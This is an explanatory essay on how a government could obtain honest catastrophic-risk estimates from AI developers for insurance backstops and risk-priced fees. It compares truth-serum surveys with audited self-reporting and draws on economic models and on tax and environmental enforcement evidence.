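# Audited self-reporting or truth serums: two ways to learn what AI developers know about their own risks

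## Why would a government need AI developers' own risk estimates, and how could it get honest ones?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make most of the world's most capable AI models. These developers, and many outside researchers, warn that future models could help terrorists make biological weapons, set off a financial collapse or escape human control. Experts disagree widely about how likely such disasters are, but a government has to settle on a figure if it wants to insure the public against them, charge developers for the risk, or decide which models need stricter rules. The companies hold much of the relevant information, including unpublished test results, records of near-accidents and their engineers' knowledge of the weak points in their safeguards.

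The government could ask developers for their estimates, but a developer gains from giving a low one whenever a fee or a rule depends on it. Suppose an agency puts the harm from some disaster at $1 trillion and charges each developer that sum multiplied by the developer's probability of causing the disaster. A developer that believes its probability is 1 in 1,000 owes $1 billion if it reports that estimate, and $100 million if it reports 1 in 10,000. Lying saves it $900 million, and hardly anyone outside the company could tell.

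Economists have studied two ways to get honest estimates. Under audited self-reporting, which most countries use to collect income tax, firms report on themselves, and officials check some of the reports and penalize firms for false ones. A truth serum is a payment rule meant to reward honest answers the most. It sets each payment by comparing the answer with other people's answers, without checking the facts.

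### Harms too large for the courts

Governments often rely on liability law to control dangerous activities, since people are more careful when they must pay for the harm they cause. This incentive weakens when the harm exceeds what a firm owns. Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it could not pay the full harm or penalty, and the part it could not pay does not deter it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000, who will treat a $100,000 accident as though it cost $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility worth a hundred million dollars might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on safety because it can lose only what it owns. Such a firm also has less reason to buy full insurance, since much of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

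Whether an AI developer could pay for an accident depends on the accident's size. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout, a researcher at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, considered which developers could pay $20 billion, which he estimates is about the most cover any company can buy. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, that smaller firms such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might if their investors put in more money. His financial figures are now out of date. He put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion, but it had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a source cited by Reuters in August. Richer developers can pay for bigger accidents, but some accidents would still cost more than they could pay, and nobody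 could sue after one that killed everyone. Trout elsewhere cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, while the whole American property and casualty insurance industry holds a surplus of about $1.1 trillion.

For losses that private insurers cannot cover, the state has sometimes offered an indemnity, a promise to cover a firm's liability above some amount. The American model is the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes its three layers: commercial insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the third layer. A government that makes such a promise in advance can ask for something in return, including a premium.

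A risk-priced premium, one that rises with the estimated risk, can give developers some of the incentive to make their models safer that liability fails to provide. The nuclear programme gave operators little incentive of this kind. It set each plant's indemnity fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by fixed factors, so an operator could lower the fee only by building a smaller plant. Setting a risk-priced premium requires an estimate of the risk.

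Officials could estimate the risks themselves, but in the nuclear case the government's estimate was less accurate than the insurers'. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, recounts that in the 1970s nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, while the latest government report at the time expected one in 20,000. The insurers' estimate proved to be the right order of magnitude. They had their own money at stake, which is some evidence for giving forecasters a financial reason to be right. But nuclear insurers also send engineers to inspect the plants, so the episode does not show that a financial incentive alone would have been enough.

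No government has yet set up such a scheme for AI. Trout and colleagues list a backstop among the institutions still to be built. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges Congress to prepare a layered backstop modeled on the nuclear one.

### A fee priced by survey

The most specific plan for pricing the risk is in Trout (2024), *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, a short workshop paper he wrote as an independent researcher. It proposes an "AI Disaster Insurance Program" that every developer above a certain scale would have to join. Scale is measured in effective compute, which is the number of calculations used to train a model multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms. These developers would pay an indemnity fee for each training run, and the fee would rise with effective compute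 and estimated risk. The money could then pay for safety research.

A government agency would decide how bad each kind of disaster would be. The probabilities would come from a survey, perhaps yearly, of public and private experts, including the developers. They would estimate the likelihood of a given disaster over a given period for a given quantity of compute. The agency would set the fee schedule until the next survey, and a developer that skipped a survey could not train a new frontier model until the next one.

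It is hard to pay people in a way that rewards honest answers to questions like these. For ordinary forecasts, the problem was solved long ago. One can pay a weather forecaster using a proper scoring rule, which scores each forecast against the actual weather. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) gives the standard result that an honest forecast then earns the most on average, whatever anyone else reports. But the method needs an outcome to score the forecast against. A catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening will most likely never happen, and its absence is almost no evidence about whether the right figure was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

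Trout therefore turns to the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. The rule rewards accurate predictions and answers that prove more common than people predicted, so no one needs to know which answer is true. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives a simple example in which half the respondents choose an answer. They score well if the average prediction was a quarter and badly if it was three quarters.

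The serum guarantees an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Honesty is therefore your best strategy if the other respondents are honest, but the guarantee no longer holds if you expect them to lie. One might expect developers in particular to lie, because they pay the fee, and much of Trout's design is meant to deal with them.

His main precaution is to make developers a small minority. If the vast majority of respondents are independent experts with no stake in the fees, each respondent can expect most of the others to be honest. Insurers and government agencies without conflicts of interest could answer as well. Having many respondents also reduces what a developer gains by lying. If the agency in the example above averaged 100 answers, a developer that lowered its figure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would save $9 million instead of $900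 million. (Trout does not say how the agency would combine the answers, and a plain average is only the simplest case.) The drawback is that if only one developer knew of a serious danger, its honest answer would move the average just as little.

Trout offers two remedies for the remaining conflict of interest. The government could raise the survey payments until they exceed what a developer saves by lying. Or it could calculate each developer's fee without using that developer's own answer. Developers might then agree to understate the risk to lower one another's fees, but any of them could break the agreement without raising its own fee, and its rivals would pay more. Trout likens this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each gains by defecting.

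Leaving a developer's own answer out of its fee calculation removes the direct reward for understating risk. But it also bases the fee on the opinions of people who know less about the developer's models than it does, although that inside knowledge was the reason for asking it. A developer whose answer affects only its competitors' fees may also prefer to exaggerate. Trout does not address either problem. He also leaves it unclear how much the fee would differ between two developers that train at the same scale but have different safeguards. If it depended on compute alone, it would resemble the nuclear fee that he criticises.

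To protect the survey itself, the government would also fine collusion heavily and pay modest rewards to whistleblowers. Participants would be barred from polling experts themselves shortly beforehand, because the serum works only if people's predictions about others come from their own knowledge of the subject. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a major drawback of the Bayesian Truth Serum is that it needs a large pool of respondents, since it compares predictions with how often people actually give each answer. Trout's survey would need a pool that is large, well informed about frontier models and mostly free of ties to the companies that build them.

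He says he is confident in the theory but asks for more tests of how it works in practice. He still considered the problem open when he later advertised for research fellows through MATS, a research programme. *Cristian Trout*, the MATS page with that advertisement, describes forecasting catastrophic AI risk well enough to price it as "the critical challenge" for a good backstop. It suggests modified prediction markets or peer prediction, the wider family of payment rules that score a report against peers' reports.

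Even if the survey secured honest answers, the risk estimates could still be too low. In a companion paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) argues that the most successful developers are probably the ones that most underestimate the risks, because the least worried firm is the most willing to press ahead. Economists call this the winner's curse.

### Report, audit, penalty

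The older method, audited self-reporting, starts from the same question but checks some of the answers. Income tax works this way. A taxpayer knows her income better than the tax office does and gains by understating it, so the tax office examines some of the returns and fines her if it finds that she lied. Regulators use versions of this method in environmental and safety law. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that one advantage of self-reporting is that the authority saves the cost of detecting those who come forward.

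In the simplest version of audited self-reporting, an AI developer would file its risk estimate together with the tests and reasoning behind it. The authority would select some reports at random and send auditors to compare them with the company's records. A developer whose report proved false would pay the fee it should have paid, plus a penalty.

Most of the argument about such a scheme concerns three quantities. The audit probability is the chance that the authority examines a given report. The catch rate is the chance that an audit of a false report finds it to be false. The misreporting penalty is what the firm pays for a false report beyond what it would have owed for a true one. If the authority audits one report in ten, and its auditors recognise half of the false reports they audit, a firm that lies has a 1 in 20 chance of being caught. Here too it matters whether a firm is judgment-proof,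 since a penalty it could not pay would deter it no more than damages it could not pay.

The auditors also have to be independent of the firm. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, warns that letting developers pick their own safety auditors creates a conflict of interest. He would rather require liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own capital on the assessments. Insurers have also had to learn to check for themselves. Trout reports that cyber insurers used to rely on long annual questionnaires that clients filled in about their own security, but now scan clients' systems continuously.

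An auditor compares a report with evidence, such as test results, incident logs or the figures managers use internally, while a truth serum compares it with other reports. Suppose a developer believes the risk is 1 in 100 but reports 1 in 1,000. An auditor might find an internal memo with the higher figure. A truth serum would not use the memo, and whether the answer hurt the developer's score would depend on what everyone else said and predicted. If most respondents distorted their answers in the same way, the scores might not reveal it. An audit does not depend on other firms' honesty, but it needs records to check, and a probability of catastrophe leaves fewer of them than a salary does.

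Trout considered government estimates backed by inspection but preferred the truth serum. Trout argued that it should cost less, gather a wider range of private information more reliably, let developers reveal what their secrets imply about risk without revealing the secrets, and make their relationship with the government more cooperative.

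## How do audits and penalties make the honest report the cheapest one?

A developer that understates its risk saves part of its fee for certain but pays a penalty if auditors find the lie. Audited self-reporting works if understating risk loses money on average, so the authority has to decide how often to audit and how large the penalty should be.

In *Crime and Punishment*, an economic analysis first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. He meant this to cover tax evasion and other white-collar crime as well as robbery and murder. On this view, an offender weighs the gain against the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the example of an act that does $1,000 of harm and an authority that catches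 one offender in four. A fine of $4,000 then costs offenders $1,000 on average, so they commit the act only if they gain more than the harm they do. In general, the fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of catching the offender, a formula Polinsky and Shavell trace to Jeremy Bentham in 1789.

Becker also considered the cost of catching offenders. He cited estimates that American authorities spent about $2,000 per arrest for one of seven major felonies in 1965. Raising fines costs the public very little by comparison, because a fine only moves money from one person to another. In the example above, the authority could raise the fine to $10,000 and catch one offender in ten. Offenders would still pay $1,000 on average, and the public would spend much less on enforcement. In *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, Fleury (2019) summarises Becker's wider conclusion that crime and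 the fight against it both impose losses on society, so the authority should choose the punishment and the probability of conviction that minimise the total loss.

An authority can replace audits with bigger fines only up to a point, because some offenders can't pay them. Polinsky and Shavell add that the best fine for people who dislike risk is generally below the maximum, because a rare but ruinous fine is a heavy burden on them. Becker also noted that people with experience of the courts commonly believe that raising the probability of punishment deters more than raising its size. If they are right, very rare audits backed by enormous penalties would deter less than multiplying the probability by the penalty suggests.

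### A discount for confessing

Becker modelled offenders who wait to see whether the authority finds them, and later economists added self-reporting. Harford (1987), in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, modelled a profit-maximising firm that must report its own pollution to a regulator that cannot perfectly enforce either its pollution standard or its reporting rule. Kaplow and Shavell asked what the best scheme with self-reporting looks like and whether it beats the best scheme without it.

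In their simplest model, people choose whether to commit a single harmful act. The authority examines people at random with probability p. An examination always reveals whether someone committed the act, and offenders who are caught pay a sanction s. An offender may instead confess, pay a smaller charge r, and face no further penalty. He expects to pay p times s if he stays silent, so he confesses when r is no more than that. Polinsky and Shavell give an example in which the fine is $1,000 and the probability of detection is 10%. Silence then costs $100 on average, so an offender will confess if the charge is $95, or even $99.

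Charging offenders who report themselves $99 instead of the $1,000 fine hardly weakens deterrence. With a 10% chance of being caught, someone deciding whether to commit the act already expected to lose only $100 by it. The discount gives those who do commit it a reason to report it afterwards.

Self-reporting saves the authority money on detection. Suppose that 200 firms out of 1,000 break a rule, that the authority examines 10% of firms, and that each examination costs $10,000. Without confessions it makes 100 examinations and spends $1 million. If the 200 offenders confess, it examines 10% of the remaining 800 and spends $800,000, and the same firms break the rule as before. Kaplow and Shavell proved that any enforcement scheme without self-reporting can be replaced by one with self-reporting that produces the same behaviour at a lower cost. They also found that with self-reporting some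 enforcement is always worthwhile, even when examinations are so expensive that an authority without self-reporting would do best to make none. This is because when the charge and the probability of examination are both close to zero, nearly everyone commits the act and confesses to it, so there is hardly anyone left to examine and a little more enforcement costs very little.

Self-reporting also exposes offenders to less risk, since they pay a known sum instead of facing a small chance of a large penalty. Kaplow and Shavell's 1991 working paper shows how the public gains too. Suppose a firm would pay up to $130 to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000. The authority can charge it more than the expected loss of $100, still get a confession, and use the extra money to cut taxes.

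Self-reporting can also save the public the expense of prison. Without it, the authority has to imprison the offenders it catches. If the threat of prison for staying silent persuades every offender to confess and pay a fine, the state gets the deterrence without imprisoning anyone, but only as long as examinations never go wrong.

### Why the lowest reports need the most audits

A developer's risk report is more complicated than a confession because the developer can choose among many answers. Kaplow and Shavell also worked out a model with many acts that differ in how harmful they are. Each person reports which act he committed, or that he committed none, and pays a charge that depends on the report. The authority then audits some reports, at rates that may also depend on the report. A risk-priced premium fits this model if running a system with a 1% yearly risk of disaster counts as one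 act and running a system with a 0.1% risk counts as another. For the model to fit, an auditor must be able to tell the two apart, which is much harder than telling whether a factory dumped waste.

In this example with invented figures, the government promises to cover $100 billion of a developer's liability for an AI disaster and charges a yearly premium equal to that sum multiplied by the developer's reported risk. The developer can report a yearly risk of 1%, 0.4% or 0.1%, for a premium of $1 billion, $400 million or $100 million. Its true risk is 1%, so its honest premium is $1 billion. The law limits what the authority can take from a developer in a year, premium and penalties together, to $5 billion.

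A charge for risk is also easier to pay than the damage itself. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a substandard storage tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. The owner might be able to pay $1 million for using the tank but not $10 million after a rupture.

If the developer instead reports 0.1%, it pays $100 million and saves $900 million. If the authority audits it and finds the truth, it pays another $4.9 billion, which brings its total to the $5 billion limit. Honesty is therefore cheaper when the audit probability multiplied by $4.9 billion exceeds $900 million, which requires a probability above 18.4%. A report of 0.4% saves $600 million and risks another $4.6 billion, so the audit probability has to be above 13.0%. A report of 1% needs no audits, because no developer would pay the highest premium without owing it.

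Kaplow and Shavell's general formula for the audit probability is

(R − r) / (S − r),

where r is the charge for the report in question, R is the highest charge on the schedule and S is the most that the authority can make anyone pay in total. The numerator is what the most tempted liar saves. The denominator is what he loses if an audit exposes him.

| Reported risk | Premium | Saving if the true risk is 1% | Audit probability, if every audit finds the truth | Audit probability, if audits recognise half of false reports |
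|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $100 million | $900 million | 18.4% | 36.7% |
| 0.4% | $400 million | $600 million | 13.0% | 26.1% |
| 1% | $1 billion | none | 0 | 0 |

The $4.9 billion consists of the $900 million of premium that the developer tried to avoid and a $4 billion misreporting penalty. The required audit probability is the missing premium divided by the sum of the missing premium and the penalty. If the authority could collect only the missing premium, it would have to audit every low report, since a developer that escaped even once in a hundred times would gain on average from lying. The penalty allows the authority to audit only some of them. If the limit were $10 billion instead of $5 billion, the audit probability for a report of 0.1% would fall from 18.4% to 9.1%.

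To derive the formula, Kaplow and Shavell need to consider only schemes under which everyone tells the truth. If a scheme led everyone who had committed act A to report act B, the authority could give reports of A the same charge and audit rate as reports of B, and the same people would pay the same amounts without lying. The authority can then set the penalty for lying as high as possible, because nobody lies and so nobody pays it. People whose audits confirm their reports should pay nothing extra. If they did, the authority could abolish that payment and raise the charge for the report by the same amount on average. Honest people would be no worse off, the report would be less attractive to liars, and the authority could audit it less.

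The audit rate has to deter the developer with the most to gain from underreporting, so it is higher than the others require. A developer whose true risk is 0.4% would save only $300 million by reporting 0.1%, while an audit probability of 18.4% would cost it $900 million on average. Raising the top premium therefore raises the audit rate for every lower report. Suppose the authority added a fourth report, a risk of 2% with a premium of $2 billion, and kept the $5 billion limit. It would have to audit 38.8% of the reports of 0.1%, 34.8% of the reports of 0.4%, and 25% of the reports of 1%, which previously needed no audits. If the schedule went up to 5%, the top premium would equal the limit. A developer with that risk would then pay no more if caught underreporting than if it had been honest, so the authority would have to audit every lower report.

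In Kaplow and Shavell's best scheme, the charge for the most harmful act is less than the full harm it does. This is partly because raising the top charge, though it deters more people from the worst acts, also requires the authority to audit more of the people who report lesser ones. In the example, the government might do better to charge somewhat less than $1 billion for a 1% risk.

A developer's report may also affect more than its premium. Suppose a report of 1% would require the developer to delay a model, costing it $600 million, and an audit would come too late to impose the delay. Reporting 0.1% would then gain it $1.5 billion, and the authority would need an audit probability of 30.6% instead of 18.4%. An authority that uses the same report to set a fee and to decide which models need stricter rules could therefore audit too little if it counted only the fee.

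### When audits make mistakes

The analysis so far assumes that every audit finds the truth. Kaplow and Shavell also considered an authority that sometimes clears the guilty. If an audit clears an offender with probability q, he expects to pay p times (1 − q) times s for staying silent, and the charge for confessing must not exceed that. The catch rate, 1 − q, affects the expected penalty in the same way as the audit probability, so an authority that recognises half of the false reports it audits has to audit twice as many reports to deter the same lie. In the example, the audit probabilities rise from 18.4% to 36.7% and from 13.0% to 26.1%.

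For a report of 0.1%, the audit probability multiplied by the catch rate must be at least 18.4%. If the catch rate is below 18.4%, even auditing every developer every year won't deter the lie, and the authority can only raise the penalty. With a catch rate of 10% and an audit of every report, the limit on total payments would have to rise from $5 billion to $9.1 billion.

Most of the literature on auditing is about how to do fewer audits, which makes sense for a tax office with millions of returns. An AI regulator would have very few reports to examine. If five developers all reported 0.1%, an audit probability of 18.4% would mean about one audit a year, and auditing all five every year might be affordable. The catch rate is therefore likely to matter more than the audit probability, since the authority can't raise it just by deciding to, as it can with the number of audits.

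Kaplow and Shavell found that examination errors increase the advantage of self-reporting over enforcement without it. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, an authority whose examinations miss half of the offenders has to examine 20% of firms instead of 10%, so the 200 confessions save it 40 examinations instead of 20. Both kinds of enforcement still work worse than they would with accurate examinations.

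Audits can also penalise honest developers. Suppose that auditors recognise half of the false reports and wrongly reject 5% of the true ones. A developer that truthfully reports a risk of 0.1% faces a 36.7% chance of an audit and, if audited, a 5% chance of paying another $4.9 billion. That costs it $90 million a year on average, almost as much as its premium. Wrongful penalties also weaken the incentive to become safer. A developer that cuts its risk from 1% to 0.1% should save $900 million a year, but the expected cost of these penalties reduces the saving to $810 million.

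The risk of punishing innocent people is a reason not to set the highest possible penalty, which would be the best choice if audits made no mistakes. Polinsky and Shavell note that people who obey a rule often far outnumber those who break it, so sparing the innocent the risk of a wrongful fine can justify a much lower fine. The problem is more severe in Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, because if every offender confesses, anyone the authority punishes for false reporting is innocent.

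### Refunds, collection costs and concealment

Economists studied the auditing of private reports before anyone applied the idea to law enforcement. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Robert Townsend (1979) considered two parties who share a risk when only one sees the outcome and the other must pay to check it. Under the best of the contracts he mainly studied, the informed party pays a fixed sum without a check when things go well, and the other party checks only when the informed party reports a bad outcome. A loan works this way, since the lender examines the borrower's accounts only if the borrower says he cannot pay.

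Such a contract settles in advance which reports lead to a check. It is usually cheaper to check only some of these, chosen at random. Kim Border and Joel Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, studied an authority that wants to collect money from people whose wealth it cannot see. The authority does best by charging people more, and auditing them less often, when they report more wealth. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, found that audits should also be random when people dislike risk. Kaplow and Shavell say that this work, like their own, generally calls for the heaviest penalties for lying, none for telling the truth, and more audits of reports that lead to lower payments.

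Border and Sobel, and Mookherjee and Png, also let the authority reward people whose audits confirm their reports. Kaplow and Shavell left rewards out because governments do not normally pay them, though they acknowledge that rewards could improve their scheme. In the running example, the authority could charge $200 million instead of $100 million for a report of 0.1%, and pay $600 million to any developer whose audit confirmed it. With an audit probability of 16.7%, an honest developer would still pay $100 million on average. The audit probability can fall from 18.4% to 16.7% because a liar would pay the $200 million without getting the reward. This reduction is small, and it is smaller still if auditors miss some lies, because the liars they miss also get the reward.

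Self-reporting also has costs. Arun Malik (1993), in *Self-Reporting and the Design of Policies for Regulating Stochastic Pollution*, found that a regulator that relies on self-reports can audit firms less often but has to punish them more often, since every firm that admits a violation pays something. Kaplow and Shavell independently found the same trade-off. In the example of the 1,000 firms, each confession spares the authority a 10% chance of a $10,000 examination, which saves $1,000 on average. But the authority has to collect a payment from every offender instead of one in ten, so self-reporting loses money if collecting a payment costs more than about $1,100. Kaplow and Shavell think such costs help to explain why drivers do not have to report their own illegal left turns. Collection costs would hardly matter for a few developers that pay premiums of hundreds of millions of dollars.

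Besides reducing examinations and risk, self-reporting discourages spending on concealment. Robert Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, considered offenders who can spend money to make detection less likely. That spending is a waste for society, and an offender who confesses has no reason to do it.

An authority also has to base its audit rates on the catch rate that would remain after a developer tried to hide the truth. Suppose it assumes a catch rate of one half and audits 36.7% of the developers that report 0.1%. A developer that lies might be able to halve the catch rate to one quarter, for example by keeping its real estimates out of writing and telling its engineers not to discuss them. This would cut its expected payments after an audit from $900 million to $450 million, so lying would be cheaper than honesty if the concealment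 cost less than $450 million. With a catch rate of one quarter, the authority would need to audit 73.5% of these reports. A higher penalty makes lying riskier, but it also makes concealment worth more to a developer that still lies.

### What the arithmetic assumes

Honesty is the cheapest choice in these models because of several assumptions, and each could fail for an AI developer.

For audits and penalties to produce an honest report, the person reporting has to know the truth. Kaplow and Shavell mention a firm that does not realise that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. It will file a false report however large the penalty, because it does not know that the report is false. In their working paper, they consider raising the expected penalty until such firms find it worthwhile to investigate. They warn that this may not be worthwhile overall, because every uninformed firm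 would have to pay for an investigation, whereas the audits this saves would have taken place only some of the time. The running example assumes that the developer knows its risk is 1%, but a real developer may have no figure, or several.

The audit must sometimes find the truth, and the catch rate could be very low because so few records lie behind a probability of catastrophe. The developer's own estimate of the catch rate also matters. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that some people misreport because they know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely. Suppose the authority sets its audits for a catch rate of one half, but a developer knows that an audit of its records would catch the lie only one time in ten. Reporting 0.1% then costs the developer about $280 million on average, including the premium, while reporting truthfully costs $1 billion.

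The authority also has to be able to collect the penalty. Kaplow and Shavell interpret the maximum sanction as a person's wealth, so the maximum is lower for a developer with few assets. If a developer could pay only $2 billion in total, the authority would have to audit 47.4% of reports of 0.1% instead of 18.4%, even if its audits never failed. Polinsky and Shavell note that prison sentences for employees can be valuable when a firm cannot control its employees through pay and dismissal alone. The law may not allow penalties as large as those in the example.

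Finally, developers have to believe that the audits will happen. Polinsky and Shavell point out that people respond to the probability of punishment they perceive, so if developers take a year to notice that the authority has become stricter, the extra enforcement may achieve little in that year. A deeper problem is that the authority has less reason to audit once audits have worked. If every developer reports honestly, an audit costs money and finds nothing, so an authority with a tight budget will be tempted to skip it. Developers who foresee this have reason to lie. Kaplow and Shavell assume that the authority chooses its audit rates in advance and keeps to them. A law that fixed the rates, or auditors with a budget of their own, would make that commitment easier to believe.

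## How honest are audited self-reports in tax, environmental and safety enforcement?

In the models of Becker and of Kaplow and Shavell, people lie whenever lying leaves them better off on average. Tax offices, environmental agencies and workplace inspectors have relied on self-reports for decades, so their experience shows how far real people and firms behave this way. That experience is hard to interpret, because a researcher can tell whether a report is honest only by learning the truth some other way. Officials also tend to audit people and firms they already suspect, so their records make taxpayers and firms in general look less honest than they are. The most reliable studies choose whom to audit at random.

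### Income that someone else also reports

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, analysed an experiment on a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer, had also reported to the tax authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported about 95% of all income, so Danes as a whole evaded little tax.

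American figures show the same pattern. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) projects that the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time, was $696 billion for 2022. The Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* reports that taxpayers state wages and salaries with 99% accuracy. The net misreporting rate is about 55% for income with little or no third-party reporting, which includes some earnings from sole proprietorships, farms and rents. According to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*, individuals who understate their income account for $381 billion of the gap, and 47% of that comes from income with little or no third-party reporting.

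These figures are projections. The IRS measured misreporting mainly in audits of returns for 2014 to 2016 and assumed that taxpayers behaved the same way later (CPA Practice Advisor, 2024). It also lacks the data to represent noncompliance fully in some parts of the tax system, according to *Tax Gap*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. The 55% also includes an estimate of income that IRS auditors missed. But the difference between 1% and 55% is too large for these problems to explain.

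Americans report nearly half of the income that nobody else reports to the IRS, although taxpayers who cared only about money would report none of it. The US civil penalty for tax fraud is 75% of the unpaid tax, so the IRS would have to audit 57% of returns to make honesty the cheaper choice, even if its auditors never missed anything. It audits fewer than one individual return in a hundred. Some taxpayers are probably honest on principle, and others may overestimate their chance of an audit or worry that a suspiciously low figure will attract one.

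Wages are different because the IRS can check them without an auditor. Its computers compare each return with the employer's report, which brings both the audit probability and the catch rate close to one at very little cost. A lie about wages is therefore almost certain to be caught, so a small penalty is enough to deter it.

According to the IRS, taxpayers comply more when third parties report their income, and more still when those third parties also withhold tax from it. An authority could copy withholding by collecting the highest premium from every AI developer and refunding part of it to those that showed their risk was lower. Auditors would still have to judge the evidence, but a developer that had hidden its evidence or never gathered any would pay the full premium.

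An outside party's records are a useful check on a self-report only if that party has no reason to help falsify it. *Collusive Tax Evasion by Employers and Employees* used random on-site audits of 2,462 Norwegian firms and found evidence that some employers and employees evade tax together. When an employer leaves wages off the books, the employee avoids income tax and the employer avoids payroll tax.

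The fee Trout proposes for AI developers depends partly on how much computing they use, and outsiders could confirm some of that. When a developer rents computing from a cloud company, the company could report the amount to the authority, as an employer reports wages. However, some cloud companies are also large investors in the developers they supply, so they too might benefit from a false report that lowered the fee. The fee also depends on the probability of a disaster, which no outsider records.

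### Firms that report their own violations

Under the US Clean Water Act, a factory or sewage plant that discharges waste into a river needs a permit, which limits how much of each pollutant it may release. The plant takes its own samples and sends the regulator regular reports, often monthly, comparing the results with the limits. A plant that reports a figure above the limit is admitting a violation. Officials inspect plants from time to time, and knowingly filing a false report is a crime. A plant can still lower its reported figures by running more cleanly on days when it knows it will take samples.

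To measure the honesty of reports like these, someone has to inspect similar firms independently. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle 2012) describes an experiment that did this in Norway. Kjetil Telle, an economist at Statistics Norway, helped the Norwegian Environmental Protection Agency design it. The experiment covered rules on hazardous substances in imported goods, not factory emissions. The agency had hardly enforced these rules before 2007.

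The agency listed the 1,975 firms that imported products such as electronics, toys and construction materials from Asia. It then chose firms at random for either a self-audit or an on-site audit. Both used the same form of about eight pages, with questions about the firm's knowledge of the rules, the hazardous substances in its products and its handling of hazardous waste. In a self-audit the firm filled in the form and posted it back, while in an on-site audit an official filled it in during a visit. Someone at the agency judged from each form whether the firm had broken a rule, without being told which kind of audit the form came from.

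Between 2008 and 2010, the agency found at least one violation in 54% of 114 on-site audits and in 30% of 420 self-audits. (Telle writes that self-audits found violations at "80 percent fewer" firms, but the correct figure is 44% fewer, and on-site audits found 80% more.) Because the agency chose firms at random, about 54% of the self-auditing firms, or roughly 227, should also have had a violation. Only 126 of those firms, or 56%, sent back forms that revealed one. The true share was probably lower, since the visiting officials must have missed some violations too.

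Some of the other 101 firms may not have lied. An importer, like the firm in Kaplow and Shavell's example, may not know that its goods contain a regulated chemical. Telle adds that the two kinds of audit may detect different violations. He also could not tell whether firms were more open about minor violations, because the agency did not record how serious each one was.

Telle calls the evidence of evasion much clearer than in tax, where audits found evasion of 2.8% of tax liabilities in Denmark and 4% in the United States. But the tax figures are shares of all the money owed, most of it on income that third parties also report, while Telle's are shares of firms. No third party reported on the importers the way employers report wages, so the importers are more like the sole proprietors in the American figures.

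It is hard to say whether AI developers would be more or less honest than these importers. The importers had little to gain by hiding a violation, because the agency normally sent a warning letter first and penalised only firms that failed to respond. A firm that admitted a violation mainly had to fix it. The developer in the earlier example has a much stronger reason to lie, since it saves $900 million by understating its risk. But the importers also had less to fear from lying. Although the maximum criminal penalty was 15 years in prison, the agency rarely referred anyone for prosecution. The developer would face a misreporting penalty of $4 billion.

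Self-audits are cheaper than visits, and Telle worries that agencies with shrinking budgets will rely on them too much. He suggests that firms could hire consultants to carry out or approve their self-audits, or have their accountants verify them. Firms would then be paying the outsiders who check them, which is the conflict of interest Weil warns about. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat found that auditors whom factories chose and paid routinely understated pollution.

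### Threatening audits and carrying them out

Telle also tested the models' prediction that people become more honest when the authority announces that it will audit more often. At the start of the programme, the agency sent randomly chosen importers a letter announcing that it would audit more importing firms, reminding them of their legal duties, and warning that it might report serious violations to the police. It then audited some firms that had received the letter and some that had not. Because the agency re-audited many firms from one year to the next, Telle could also see how an audit affected a firm's later behaviour.

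| Importers | Share with a violation |
|---|---|
| Received no letter | 33% |
| Received the letter announcing more audits | 41% |
| Had no audit the year before | 41% |
| Had a self-audit the year before | 29% |
| Had an on-site audit the year before | 13% |

The experiment found no reduction in violations from the letter. Firms that received it had slightly more violations, but the difference is not statistically significant, and it shrinks to two percentage points after Telle allows for the year and the type of firm. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a reduction of as much as ten points. Other studies suggest such threats have small effects. In Denmark, letters told some taxpayers that they had a 50% chance of an audit and others that an audit was certain. The letters raised reported income, but Telle describes the effects as surprisingly small.

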